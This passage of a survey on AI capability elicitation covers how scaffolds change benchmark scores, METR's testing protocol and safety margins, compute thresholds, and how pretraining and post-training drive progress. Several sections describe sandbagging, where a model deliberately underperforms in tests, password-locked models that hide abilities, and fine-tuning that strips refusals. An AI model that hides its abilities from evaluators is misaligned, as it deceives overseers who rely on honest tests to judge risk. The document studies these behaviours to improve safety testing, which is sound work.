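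The most dramatic but also most doubtful figure comes from Vats and Golev, who found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold. For one of their models, Goose's total comes to only about 750 tokens per step, which is too few to include everything a model rereads. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to a difference in how the scaffolds count tokens. OpenCode and OpenHands, which report tokens in the same way, differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

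Arjmandi had to correct a similar mistake. The paper's first version reported that the neutral scaffold cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as the vendor's for Opus, and 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.5. But the software had counted some stored input twice, and the corrected ratios are 1.3–1.6 for Opus and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The Opus range is still uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record.

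### Do stronger models need their scaffolds less?

A stronger model might recover from problems that a scaffold would otherwise have to handle. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, tested this idea with data from the company Ramp, which had run models in their own scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. In the generic scaffold, GPT-6 Luna scored 9.8 points lower and Claude Fable 5.2 only 0.4 points lower, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher.

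Across 13 models, those with higher general ability tended to lose fewer points, but the pattern was weak. Ability explained about 30% of the variation, and the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder had almost the same ability score, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8.

Starace had predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on GAIA's easier level but not on the harder one. Other comparisons are just as mixed:

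| Comparison | Weaker model: gap between scaffolds, in points | Stronger model: gap between scaffolds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easier level (Starace) | Claude Haiku 4.5: 25 | Claude Opus 4.7: 3 |
| GAIA, harder level (Starace) | Claude Haiku 4.5: 26 | Claude Opus 4.7: 28 |
| Software issues, seven scaffolds (Zheng and colleagues) | Qwen 3.6-flash: 24 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 10 |
| Everyday digital work, Codex and Qwen Code (*EverydayBench*) | GPT-5.6 Luna: 19 | GPT-6 Sol: 6 |
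| Everyday tasks, five scaffolds (Koc and colleagues) | GPT-6 Luna: 6 | GPT-6 Astra: 10 |
| Terminal-Bench 4, four scaffolds (Li and colleagues) | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 6 | Claude Opus 5: 27 |

The difficulty of the test explains part of this pattern. If a better scaffold triples a model's odds of success on every task, a model that succeeds 5% of the time rises to 14%, one at 50% rises to 75%, and one at 95% rises to 98%. The same improvement in odds adds 9, 25 or 3 points, and the gain is largest when the tasks are neither far beyond the model nor easy for it.

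The table mostly fits this explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved less than 10% of Terminal-Bench 4 in every scaffold, so there was little for a scaffold to improve. Claude Opus 5 was in the middle of the range. With ReAct, Opus 4.7 already scored 83% on GAIA's easier level but only 56% on the harder one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.2 scored only about 73% in Ramp's tests and still lost almost nothing.

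Starace's result is only weak evidence that strong models need scaffolds more, because much of the gap may come from ReAct's different tools. It is still a good reason not to assume that scaffold effects will disappear. They will probably shrink on any one benchmark as models master its tasks, then reappear when people give those models harder tasks.

The help a model needs may also depend on how strong it is. *Identical Runs, Different Results* describes an experiment that removed parts of one scaffold in turn, using four open-weight models. Having the model plan first made weaker models more accurate, but for stronger models it mainly reduced the cost of running them.

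For someone choosing among the best models, the scaffold can matter as much as the model. Koc and colleagues tested 18 models and found a typical gap of 47.9 points between the best and worst models in the same scaffold, compared with 8.3 points between scaffolds for the same model. Among the top five models, the gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between scaffolds.

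## How do safety testers find out what a model could do with better elicitation?

Testers improve the model's performance as far as they can, read the failed runs to see which failures look easy to fix, and add a safety margin for whatever they have missed. They can check their methods on models with a hidden ability they already know about, and a few good demonstrations usually bring out most of that ability. But testers can't be sure they have found everything, and after release other people can keep improving a model for a small fraction of what it cost to train.

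A success in a safety test is much more informative than a failure, because a model may fail only because the testers picked a poor scaffold. In Starace's comparison, the choice of scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 28 points. *Declare and Justify* (2024) therefore lists adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind a reassuring test result, and argues that evaluators should state and defend such assumptions openly. METR treats its published time horizons as lower bounds. According to Starace, it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others, so some of the differences between the models' time horizons could reflect tuning effort.

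### The testing procedure

The example protocol that METR (2024) published in March of that year is still in use as a reference. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing institutes, points readers to it for tests of agents. METR designed the protocol to find out whether a model could do serious harm by acting autonomously, and wanted a small team to be able to complete it in about a month for a few million dollars. Together with METR's separate guidelines on elicitation, it works roughly like this:

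1. Fine-tune the model at least to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. Give it the best available scaffold, with a command line, room to reason and a way to handle tasks that outgrow its context.
2. Run it on practice tasks, find the main causes of failure and fix them. Stop when no major cause remains, or when the top five are fixed and new ones keep appearing.
3. Run it on separate test tasks, with a compute budget of at least twice what a person's labour would cost. A task that takes someone eight hours at $50 an hour would get at least $800.
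4. Read every run that fell short of full marks and write down why.
5. Report the score, and declare that the team knows of no easy way to improve it dramatically.

What testers do about a failure depends on its cause. METR sorts failures as follows:

| Type of failure | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix works on nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
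| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but let it count in the final test |
| Tradeoff: a fix for one task may harm others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it during the test, or treat it as real after a fair attempt on the practice tasks |

METR counts a refusal as a success because a little fine-tuning would probably remove it, so it doesn't protect against someone who can train the model. Rerunning the task is more informative, though, because a model that refuses might also have failed if it had tried.

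Developers can keep refusals from hiding a model's abilities by testing a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a test of running an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one autonomously, and the released version refused. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version scored in the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that this test relied on simulation and appeared saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between strong models. The released version's refusals matter for ordinary users, but the helpful-only score better indicates what someone could do with stolen weights.

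METR also lists signs that a test result may be unreliable. A model that fails many easy tasks has probably been set up badly. Scores that vary widely on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may come from a bug, an ambiguous instruction or a lucky guess. If the total falls after testers exclude or rerun some attempts, they may be gaming the result, since a developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on dangerous tasks. METR therefore suggests having outsiders read the records of the runs and having another team later try to beat the score.

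These safeguards still depend heavily on judgement. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not confirmed that the types of failure behave as it expected. A team that lacks the skill to fix a failure could easily classify it as a real limit of the model's ability.

The UK AI Security Institute standardised its elicitation practice in July 2025 with a checklist, summarised in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers following it choose a baseline, run a pilot, keep test questions out of the data they use for tuning, and record which techniques worked and which failed. That October, the institute's *Science of Evaluations* series added a case study on reading agents' transcripts.

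The institute also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in their skill at writing prompts and building scaffolds, their knowledge of the subject, and the compute they can afford. A novice with a chatbot and an expert group running many agents could get very different results from the same model, so a single score for what the model "could do" is incomplete without a description of who is using it.

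Some models now do so well that testers hardly need to estimate what better elicitation would add. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI defines that level by what a model can do, so a demonstrated success is enough to place a model there. The quality of the elicitation matters only when testers claim that a model is below a level.

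### How large should the margin be?

METR's protocol turns test results into a time horizon, which makes it possible to see how much a margin matters. Tasks at level 0 take a person 1 to 4 minutes, those at level 1 take 4 to 16 minutes, and each further level is four times longer. The testers add up the model's average success rates at all levels to get $L$, and then calculate the horizon in hours:

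$$H=\frac{4^{L}}{60}.$$

One of METR's examples is a model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at levels 0 to 4 and on none at higher levels. Its $L$ is 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If better elicitation raised its success from 50% to 80% at level 3 and from 10% to 30% at level 4, $L$ would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours. Fairly ordinary gains in success can therefore bring a model much closer to a threshold.

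Testers have to add the margin for elicitation to the margin for chance variation in scores. If a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, METR has the developer repeat the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval is below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. More runs narrow the interval but can't correct for a bad scaffold, which lowers the score in every run.

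METR ran experiments with GPT-4 to help size the elicitation margin. After OpenAI had post-trained the model, METR's own improvements added only 8 points, and even that gain was uncertain. This might suggest that a well-trained model needs only a small margin. But METR pointed out that the gain might be larger for dangerous tasks, because OpenAI had probably optimised GPT-4 for ordinary work, so more easy improvements may remain in areas it had not trained for. METR also found that two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own very simple agent with the same model. An evaluator who used either of them without comparing it to another agent would have needed a larger margin without knowing it.

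In 2024 METR suggested, as a conservative starting point, that a model with a horizon below an hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if its developer released it or scaled it up fourfold. Testers can no longer use this threshold to clear the leading models, because the latest ones the UK AI Security Institute tested could already do most cyber tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Testers now have to examine particular dangers instead of relying on the models being too weak overall to be dangerous.

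### Checking the methods on a known hidden ability

Testers normally can't tell how much ability they have failed to find. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) measured this using models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers can get a model's full score by using the password, then measure how much of that score a method recovers without it. The main experiments tested models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, the MATH problems, explaining faults in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

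| Method | What it recovered | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Often most of the hidden ability from a single demonstration, on tasks with long answers | MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, and fault explanations never reached the full score |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's demonstrations | More than the weaker model's own score | Often far below the full score, however many demonstrations there were |
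| Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward | Most of the ability in programming and fault explanations | Slow or unsuccessful if the locked model almost never succeeded, as in mathematics |

MMLU probably takes more demonstrations because each one contains little information. An answer chosen from four letters gives at most 2 bits, while a complete program shows the model in detail what good work looks like. On the other tasks, 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4.

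The demonstrations also have to suit the model. The hidden ability to explain faults came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, which worked better than fine-tuning on the reference explanations. This is probably why fine-tuning the locked model on those explanations never restored its full score. Fine-tuning always came close to the full score when Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from the model that had supplied the hidden ability, but a real tester doesn't have those answers.

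This weakness matters most for the strongest models, because people may be unable to demonstrate what these models can do. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this point to Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, which included fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the older model's answers were too weak, the tests could have missed some of Claude 3's abilities.

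Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise good answers, but no demonstrations. In the version called expert iteration, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. If 10% of the answers are correct, there are about enough to fill all 64 places, but if only one in a thousand is correct, about half of the rounds will contain no correct answer. As in training reasoning models, reinforcement learning therefore works poorly for abilities that the model almost never shows by chance, and a tester who gets nothing from it has learned little about whether the model has them.

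Demonstrations helped with more than the problems they covered. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and could even unlock abilities hidden behind a different password. On MMLU the effect varied by subject. Demonstrations from an area where the researchers had never hidden anything did not help much. Testers can therefore probably use examples from only part of a dangerous subject, but unrelated examples are unlikely to work.

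Greenblatt and colleagues also checked whether it matters when in training a model learns to hide an ability. In an artificial task with small networks of 18 million parameters, those locked from the start of training needed 2 to 4 times as many demonstrations as those locked later, though the number was still small. A more serious concern is that the abilities hidden by the password may have been unusually easy to bring back because the main models had received special training in them. The experiments also leave out any gains from tools or much longer training. A method that fails on a password-locked model is clearly inadequate, but one that succeeds may still miss abilities hidden in other ways.

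More recent work looks inside the model. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing worse in a test. They used four open-weight models with roughly 20 to 70 billion parameters. Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, units that gather information from earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers recorded the heads' activity while a model answered honestly and while it underperformed, and sorted the heads into groups that tend to be active together. For each head $i$ they then calculated

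$$\Delta_i = k_i^{S}-k_i^{H},$$

where $k_i^S$ and $k_i^H$ are the head's share of strong connections within its group when the model is sandbagging and when it is honest. A negative value means that the head is less connected to its group during sandbagging.

Niyigaba and colleagues switched off a small share of the attention heads with the most negative values, at the last token before the answer. On MMLU, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. This held for all four models and four ways of grouping the heads, though the size of the gain varied between models. Accuracy on honest answers fell by at most 1.25 points.

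The prompts and two specially trained models came from earlier work by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) and others. The measurements reportedly also improved existing methods based on prompting and fine-tuning. The approach requires a set of honest runs for comparison and access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. If a model hid an ability on its own initiative, even when asked to do its best, testers would have no honest runs, so the results are less informative about that case.

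### What published evaluations leave out

Governments, doctors and teachers mostly learn what AI can do from published papers, and these tend to test models that are no longer the best. The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind those models are. It covers 18,574 papers on medicine, law, programming, education and science, and for 12,668 of them they could place the tested model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap for a paper is

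$$\text{index of the best model available at the time of testing}-\text{index of the best model tested}.$$

The median gap was 10.45 points in the paper's September 2026 revision (10.85 in the first version). That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year.

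The exact size of the gap depends on a guess about when the tests were run, because fewer than a fifth of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave the date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If it took place a year before, the median gap falls from 10.45 points to 3.83, close to the 3.52 they found in the 746 papers with a known date and a scored model. Much of the 10.45 may therefore come from slow publication, and researchers may have chosen better models than that figure suggests. The delay still matters to readers, since the median gap was 14.84 points when measured on the day of publication.

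Gringras and Salahshoor call this the "publication elicitation gap", but it differs from the elicitation gap that METR looks for. The publication gap compares one model with another, so a paper that tested the best model with a terrible prompt would have a gap of zero. The audit's information on elicitation is limited to what papers disclosed, and only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) gave all the settings that applied to their model, such as prompts, tools and reasoning mode. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested.

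The audit found no clear sign that papers with negative findings used especially outdated models (a difference of −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to +0.20). Even so, a published failure is poor evidence that a current model with good tools would fail, and a safety decision should not rely on one.

### Improvements after release

Even a perfect test measures only what people can get from a model today. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that fine-tuning for an enhancement typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. It cites an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, of which 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more organisations could therefore afford to improve a leading model than to train one.

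How much outsiders can change a model depends on how the developer releases it. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can write prompts, tools and scaffolds, but can fine-tune the model only as far as the developer permits. The developer can also watch for misuse and withdraw access. With open weights, anyone with the necessary hardware can fine-tune the model freely or train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. METR therefore says that a decision to release weights must account for the fine-tuning others might do.

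### Safety buffers, repeated tests and compute thresholds

A safety buffer means taking precautions before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. If $s$ is the measured score, $m$ the margin and $\tau$ the dangerous level, the developer acts once

$$s+m\ge\tau.$$

With such a buffer, which Davidson and colleagues suggested in their 2023 survey, precautions are ready before the improvements arrive. Choosing $m$ is difficult because nobody knows how well enhancements combine. Two techniques that each help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute could together match a 25-fold increase if their effects multiply, or barely more than a fivefold increase if both fix the same weakness. A buffer that covers the worst case would restrict many harmless models, but one based on a single technique could be far too small.

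Repeated testing leaves less to guess, because the safety margin only has to cover improvements made before the next test. Anthropic informally estimated that a year of better post-training is worth about three times more compute. At that rate, the margin would have to cover a factor of about 1.7 for six months, 3 for a year and 9 for two years. New tests can also use techniques that did not exist at release. However, each may take a month and cost millions of dollars, and the results help only if someone can act on them. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it, but a bad result for an open-weight model a year after release can only serve as a warning.

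Compute thresholds don't depend on elicitation. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure without being good at prompting. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also set a rough criterion for modified models, under which a company takes on the duties of a provider if it modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original model's training compute.

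For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the one-third rule applies to modifications that use more than about $3.3\times10^{24}$. An enhancement that uses 1% of the original training compute takes $10^{23}$ operations, about 33 times less than that threshold. Even reasoning training, which Ho and Berg estimated to help as much as around ten times more pretraining compute, would probably not count, because they thought it most likely required less than 20% extra compute. A new scaffold would not count either, because it involves no training.

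Setting the limit so high is defensible because thousands of companies fine-tune models for things like customer service, and a low limit would give all of them duties meant for developers of large models. Most of their changes are harmless, and the original developer usually knows the model better and has more money for testing. But the compute used for a modification is a poor measure of its danger, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove refusals or improve a narrow, harmful skill. Thresholds based on training compute also leave out inference compute, which can make up for a smaller training run, as in Ruiloba Portilla's comparison.

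Compute thresholds therefore seem useful for deciding which new models need careful testing, but unsuitable for catching dangerous modifications. If the law doesn't require most people who modify a model to test it, the original developer's tests have to allow for what those people might do. For a closed model, the developer can do this with a moderate buffer and regular retesting. The developer of an open-weight model has to get the buffer right the first time, so before release it should fine-tune the model at least as hard as a capable attacker would, and have an independent team try to elicit more.

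## How large can the gains be, and how much still depends on pretraining?

Nobody knows the total gain from all unhobbling techniques, because the separate gains don't simply multiply. We can make a rough estimate by comparing finished models whose base models predict text about equally well. By that comparison, work after pretraining produced most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 and about half of the recent progress in open-weight models. But OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster since early 2026, and post-training may work better on a stronger base model.

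### Why the gains don't multiply

Multiplying the lower bounds in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues gives absurd results. The bounds of 20 for Toolformer, 9 for chain of thought, 13 for WebGPT and 26 for solved examples multiply to about 61,000, which is more than the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Yet GPT-2 with a calculator, a web browser, some solved examples and room to write out its steps would be far less capable than GPT-4.

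Techniques often fix the same mistakes, so multiplying their gains can overstate their combined effect. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and 20 of its 40 failures are arithmetic slips. A calculator fixes all 20. Without the calculator, a majority vote over many answers fixes 15 of them. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the calculator's gain is equivalent to 100 times the compute, and the vote's to about 32 times. Multiplying these gives about 3,200, but using both techniques still fixes only 20 problems, so the combined gain is 100.

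Techniques can also make each other more effective. Suppose a coding agent finds the right file half the time, and when it does, writes a correct change half the time, so it completes 25% of its tasks. Perfecting either step alone adds 25 percentage points, but perfecting both adds 75. Reasoning training and long chains of thought seem to work this way, since a model gains little from a long chain if it hasn't learned to use one.

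A benchmark can also understate a combined gain. If one technique raises a score from 70% to 95%, another can add at most 5 points, even if it would have added more to the original model. The survey's factors come from different tests, so the product of WebGPT's 13 on question answering and a verifier's 26 on mathematics doesn't describe performance on any actual task.

The size of a gain can also depend on the model's scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might be worth 1.1 times the compute in a training run of $10^{20}$ operations, but 4 times in a run of $10^{25}$. If technique A makes a model perform like one trained with more compute, a better estimate for A and B together would therefore be

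$$G_{AB}(C)=G_A(C)\times G_B\big(C\cdot G_A(C)\big),$$

where $G(C)$ is a technique's gain for a model trained with compute $C$. Even this is only a guess, because a small model with a calculator resembles a larger model at arithmetic and not at much else.

Running costs multiply when one technique runs another repeatedly. In the survey, an answer from the search scaffold LATS cost about 80 times as much as an ordinary answer. Generating 100 LATS answers for a verifier to choose from would therefore cost about 8,000 times as much as one ordinary answer.

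Eli Lifland and Joel Becker extended the 2023 survey for SaferAI, a risk-assessment organisation, to forecast how fast compute-equivalent gains grow as people keep adding techniques to the same base model. Anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights needs such a forecast, as does a company worried about their theft. But Lifland and Becker produced only "very rough estimates" and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well techniques combine, and tests of dangerous abilities instead of an average over tasks.

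Such experiments would be expensive. Testing every combination of 10 techniques takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, set-ups, and each would have to be tested on models of several sizes to show how the gains depend on scale. It is much easier to compare finished models, which contain whatever combination their developers chose.

### Aschenbrenner's obstacles in late 2026

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner listed the remaining obstacles he expected developers to remove. One was that models didn't think before answering, and developers have almost completely removed it. Reasoning models now think by default, and on some tasks they keep improving past 10 million tokens.

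Models can also work on much longer tasks. By January 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In later tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the newest models completed most cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours when given a large token budget.

These results come from tasks with a clear goal, though, and long projects can still fail in silly ways. Willison relays a complaint from the developer Theo Browne, who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for the game Outer Wilds. Browne found the model fairly good at managing other agents on long tasks, but two hours into this one, it stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files a reviewer should write to. This is a single anecdote, but time-horizon tests would tend to miss this kind of failure because they usually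 have no user for the model to ask.

Developers have mostly worked around models' lack of long-term memory rather than fixed it. A scaffold can save notes, and models have learned to condense their own history, which was enough for the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. But the model's parameters stay the same, so a model that reads its old notes gets only the information written in them and doesn't improve through months of practice as an employee does.

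Models are very good at using a computer through a command line, as the results on coding and cybersecurity show. Anthropic released a feature for controlling a screen, mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025. Computer use is therefore less of an obstacle too, but working through a screen is harder, because the model has to interpret a new image at almost every step. Cheaper models also still struggle with everyday digital work. In *EverydayBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna passed only a third of the tasks in the better of two scaffolds.

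A model can now have access to far more information about its user's work than in 2024, because scaffolds can let it read files and some models accept a million tokens. But much of what a colleague knows is not in any file. Browne's agent had plenty of information about the project, but apparently none about which questions its user could answer.

### What the forecast got right, and why

Aschenbrenner's timing was good. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, two months before he published, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. He also expected models to master GPQA within a generation or two. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on it, and GPT-6 Astra now gets 89% on GPQA Diamond without writing out any reasoning.

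Aschenbrenner was less accurate about compute, at least for one leading company. Situational Awareness called a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 very likely by the end of 2027, and a thousandfold increase plausible. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish revealed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 took $8\times10^{24}$ to $4\times10^{25}$, so these models used at most about 12 times as much. A year of his forecast remains, and other companies may have trained larger models. Still, Anthropic made most of its progress with better methods and data rather than much larger training runs.

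Some of those better methods improved the base models instead of unhobbling them. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of the public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At $10^{19}$ operations of training compute, six years of better data helped as much as 12 times more compute, and six years of better model design and training methods helped as much as 3.7 times more. They measured this on 10 fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

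If those two factors multiply, the combined factor is about 44, or 1.6 orders of magnitude in six years. Aschenbrenner's assumed rate of half an order of magnitude a year would give 3 orders of magnitude over the same period. Small experiments with public methods probably understate what the leading companies achieved, since some improvements help more at large scale. But the experiments still show a substantial gain that didn't come from tools, scaffolds or reinforcement learning.

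The result also bears on the "data wall", Aschenbrenner's worry that developers would run out of text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and removing duplicates from Common Crawl, a public copy of the web, left only about 30 trillion tokens. Developers evidently got much more out of text by selecting and preparing it better.

### More capability at the same loss

OpenAI's publication of its pretraining record in November 2026 made a more direct comparison possible. For each of 13 models since GPT-3.5, Pachocki gave the base model's log-perplexity on code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower values mean better predictions. At 0.904, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of

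$$e^{-0.904}\approx 40\%,$$

while 0.761 corresponds to about 47%.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared these numbers with the finished models' scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the scores below, which are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

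| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Models without reasoning had been gaining 6 points a year, so they would have needed more than three and a half years to improve that much. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, though o3 also uses far more inference compute. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3, even though its base model was clearly better than o3's.

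Anthropic's models show the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively. The gain from 3.5 to 3.6 cannot come from long thinking, which Anthropic introduced with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He therefore attributes OpenAI's progress in this period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost entirely to post-training and reasoning. That seems broadly right, but two base models with equal loss may not be equally useful. For instance, adding worked solutions to the pretraining data could make reasoning much easier to draw out without making the model any better at predicting OpenAI's code.

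Open-weight models allow a similar comparison that anyone can repeat. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The study fitted

$$\text{score}=a-b\times\text{log-perplexity}+c\times\text{release date},$$

where $c$ is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, while the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year. The ratio is 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

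The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text or miscellaneous documents instead of code. But the 52% covers everything that changed over time apart from perplexity, including longer reasoning. Some of it may depend on other companies' pretraining, since developers of open-weight models can train them on the output of stronger models. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading closed models.

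### Pretraining speeds up again

The other half of Ivanov's trend comes with better base models, and OpenAI's have recently improved very quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute should lower the loss by less than the one before.

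Part of the change could come from how OpenAI measured it. The newer models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Toby Ord suspects an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, so they would predict code better without being generally better. Ivanov's results for other kinds of text suggest that the extra code makes little difference, at least for open-weight models.

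A real acceleration could still be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) says outsiders widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and unused computing power in a few quick steps. gw doesn't insist on this explanation but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

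Anthropic's record somewhat supports gw's explanation. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 0.027 a year, and then stayed flat until at least February 2025. Between Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and an unreleased model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. That is about 1.6 times the earlier rate, or 2.4 times if the earlier rate includes the flat period, and far less than seven times. A general breakthrough in pretraining would probably have affected both companies more equally.

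Capability scores haven't improved at as sharply accelerating a rate as OpenAI's loss either. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the drop of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should be worth about 50 points, but Astra scored only 27 points more than o3, even with newer post-training. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a better base model need not raise the finished model's score in proportion, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR reviewed the note presenting this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

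It is also unclear how much training compute the recent fall in loss required. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. He thinks pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the scaffold lets the model apply it. This is a useful first approximation, but reinforcement learning has sometimes added abilities that the base model did not show even after many attempts.

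### When post-training is no longer cheap

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on post-training grew. Yet GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of it. OpenAI apparently gained more from heavy post-training on a smaller base model than from making the base model larger. xAI went further with Grok 4 in 2025, reporting about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

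Post-training on this scale weakens the idea that unhobbling unlocks capability with little compute. OpenAI's argument that InstructGPT's training was too small to teach the model much can't apply to a stage that uses as much compute as pretraining. Few outsiders could afford to add such a stage to someone else's model.

A high price also reduces the net benefit. Suppose post-training takes $r$ times as much compute as pretraining, and its compute-equivalent gain is $G$. The developer could have spent the same total on a pretraining run $1+r$ times as large, so the advantage over doing that is

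$$\frac{G}{1+r}.$$

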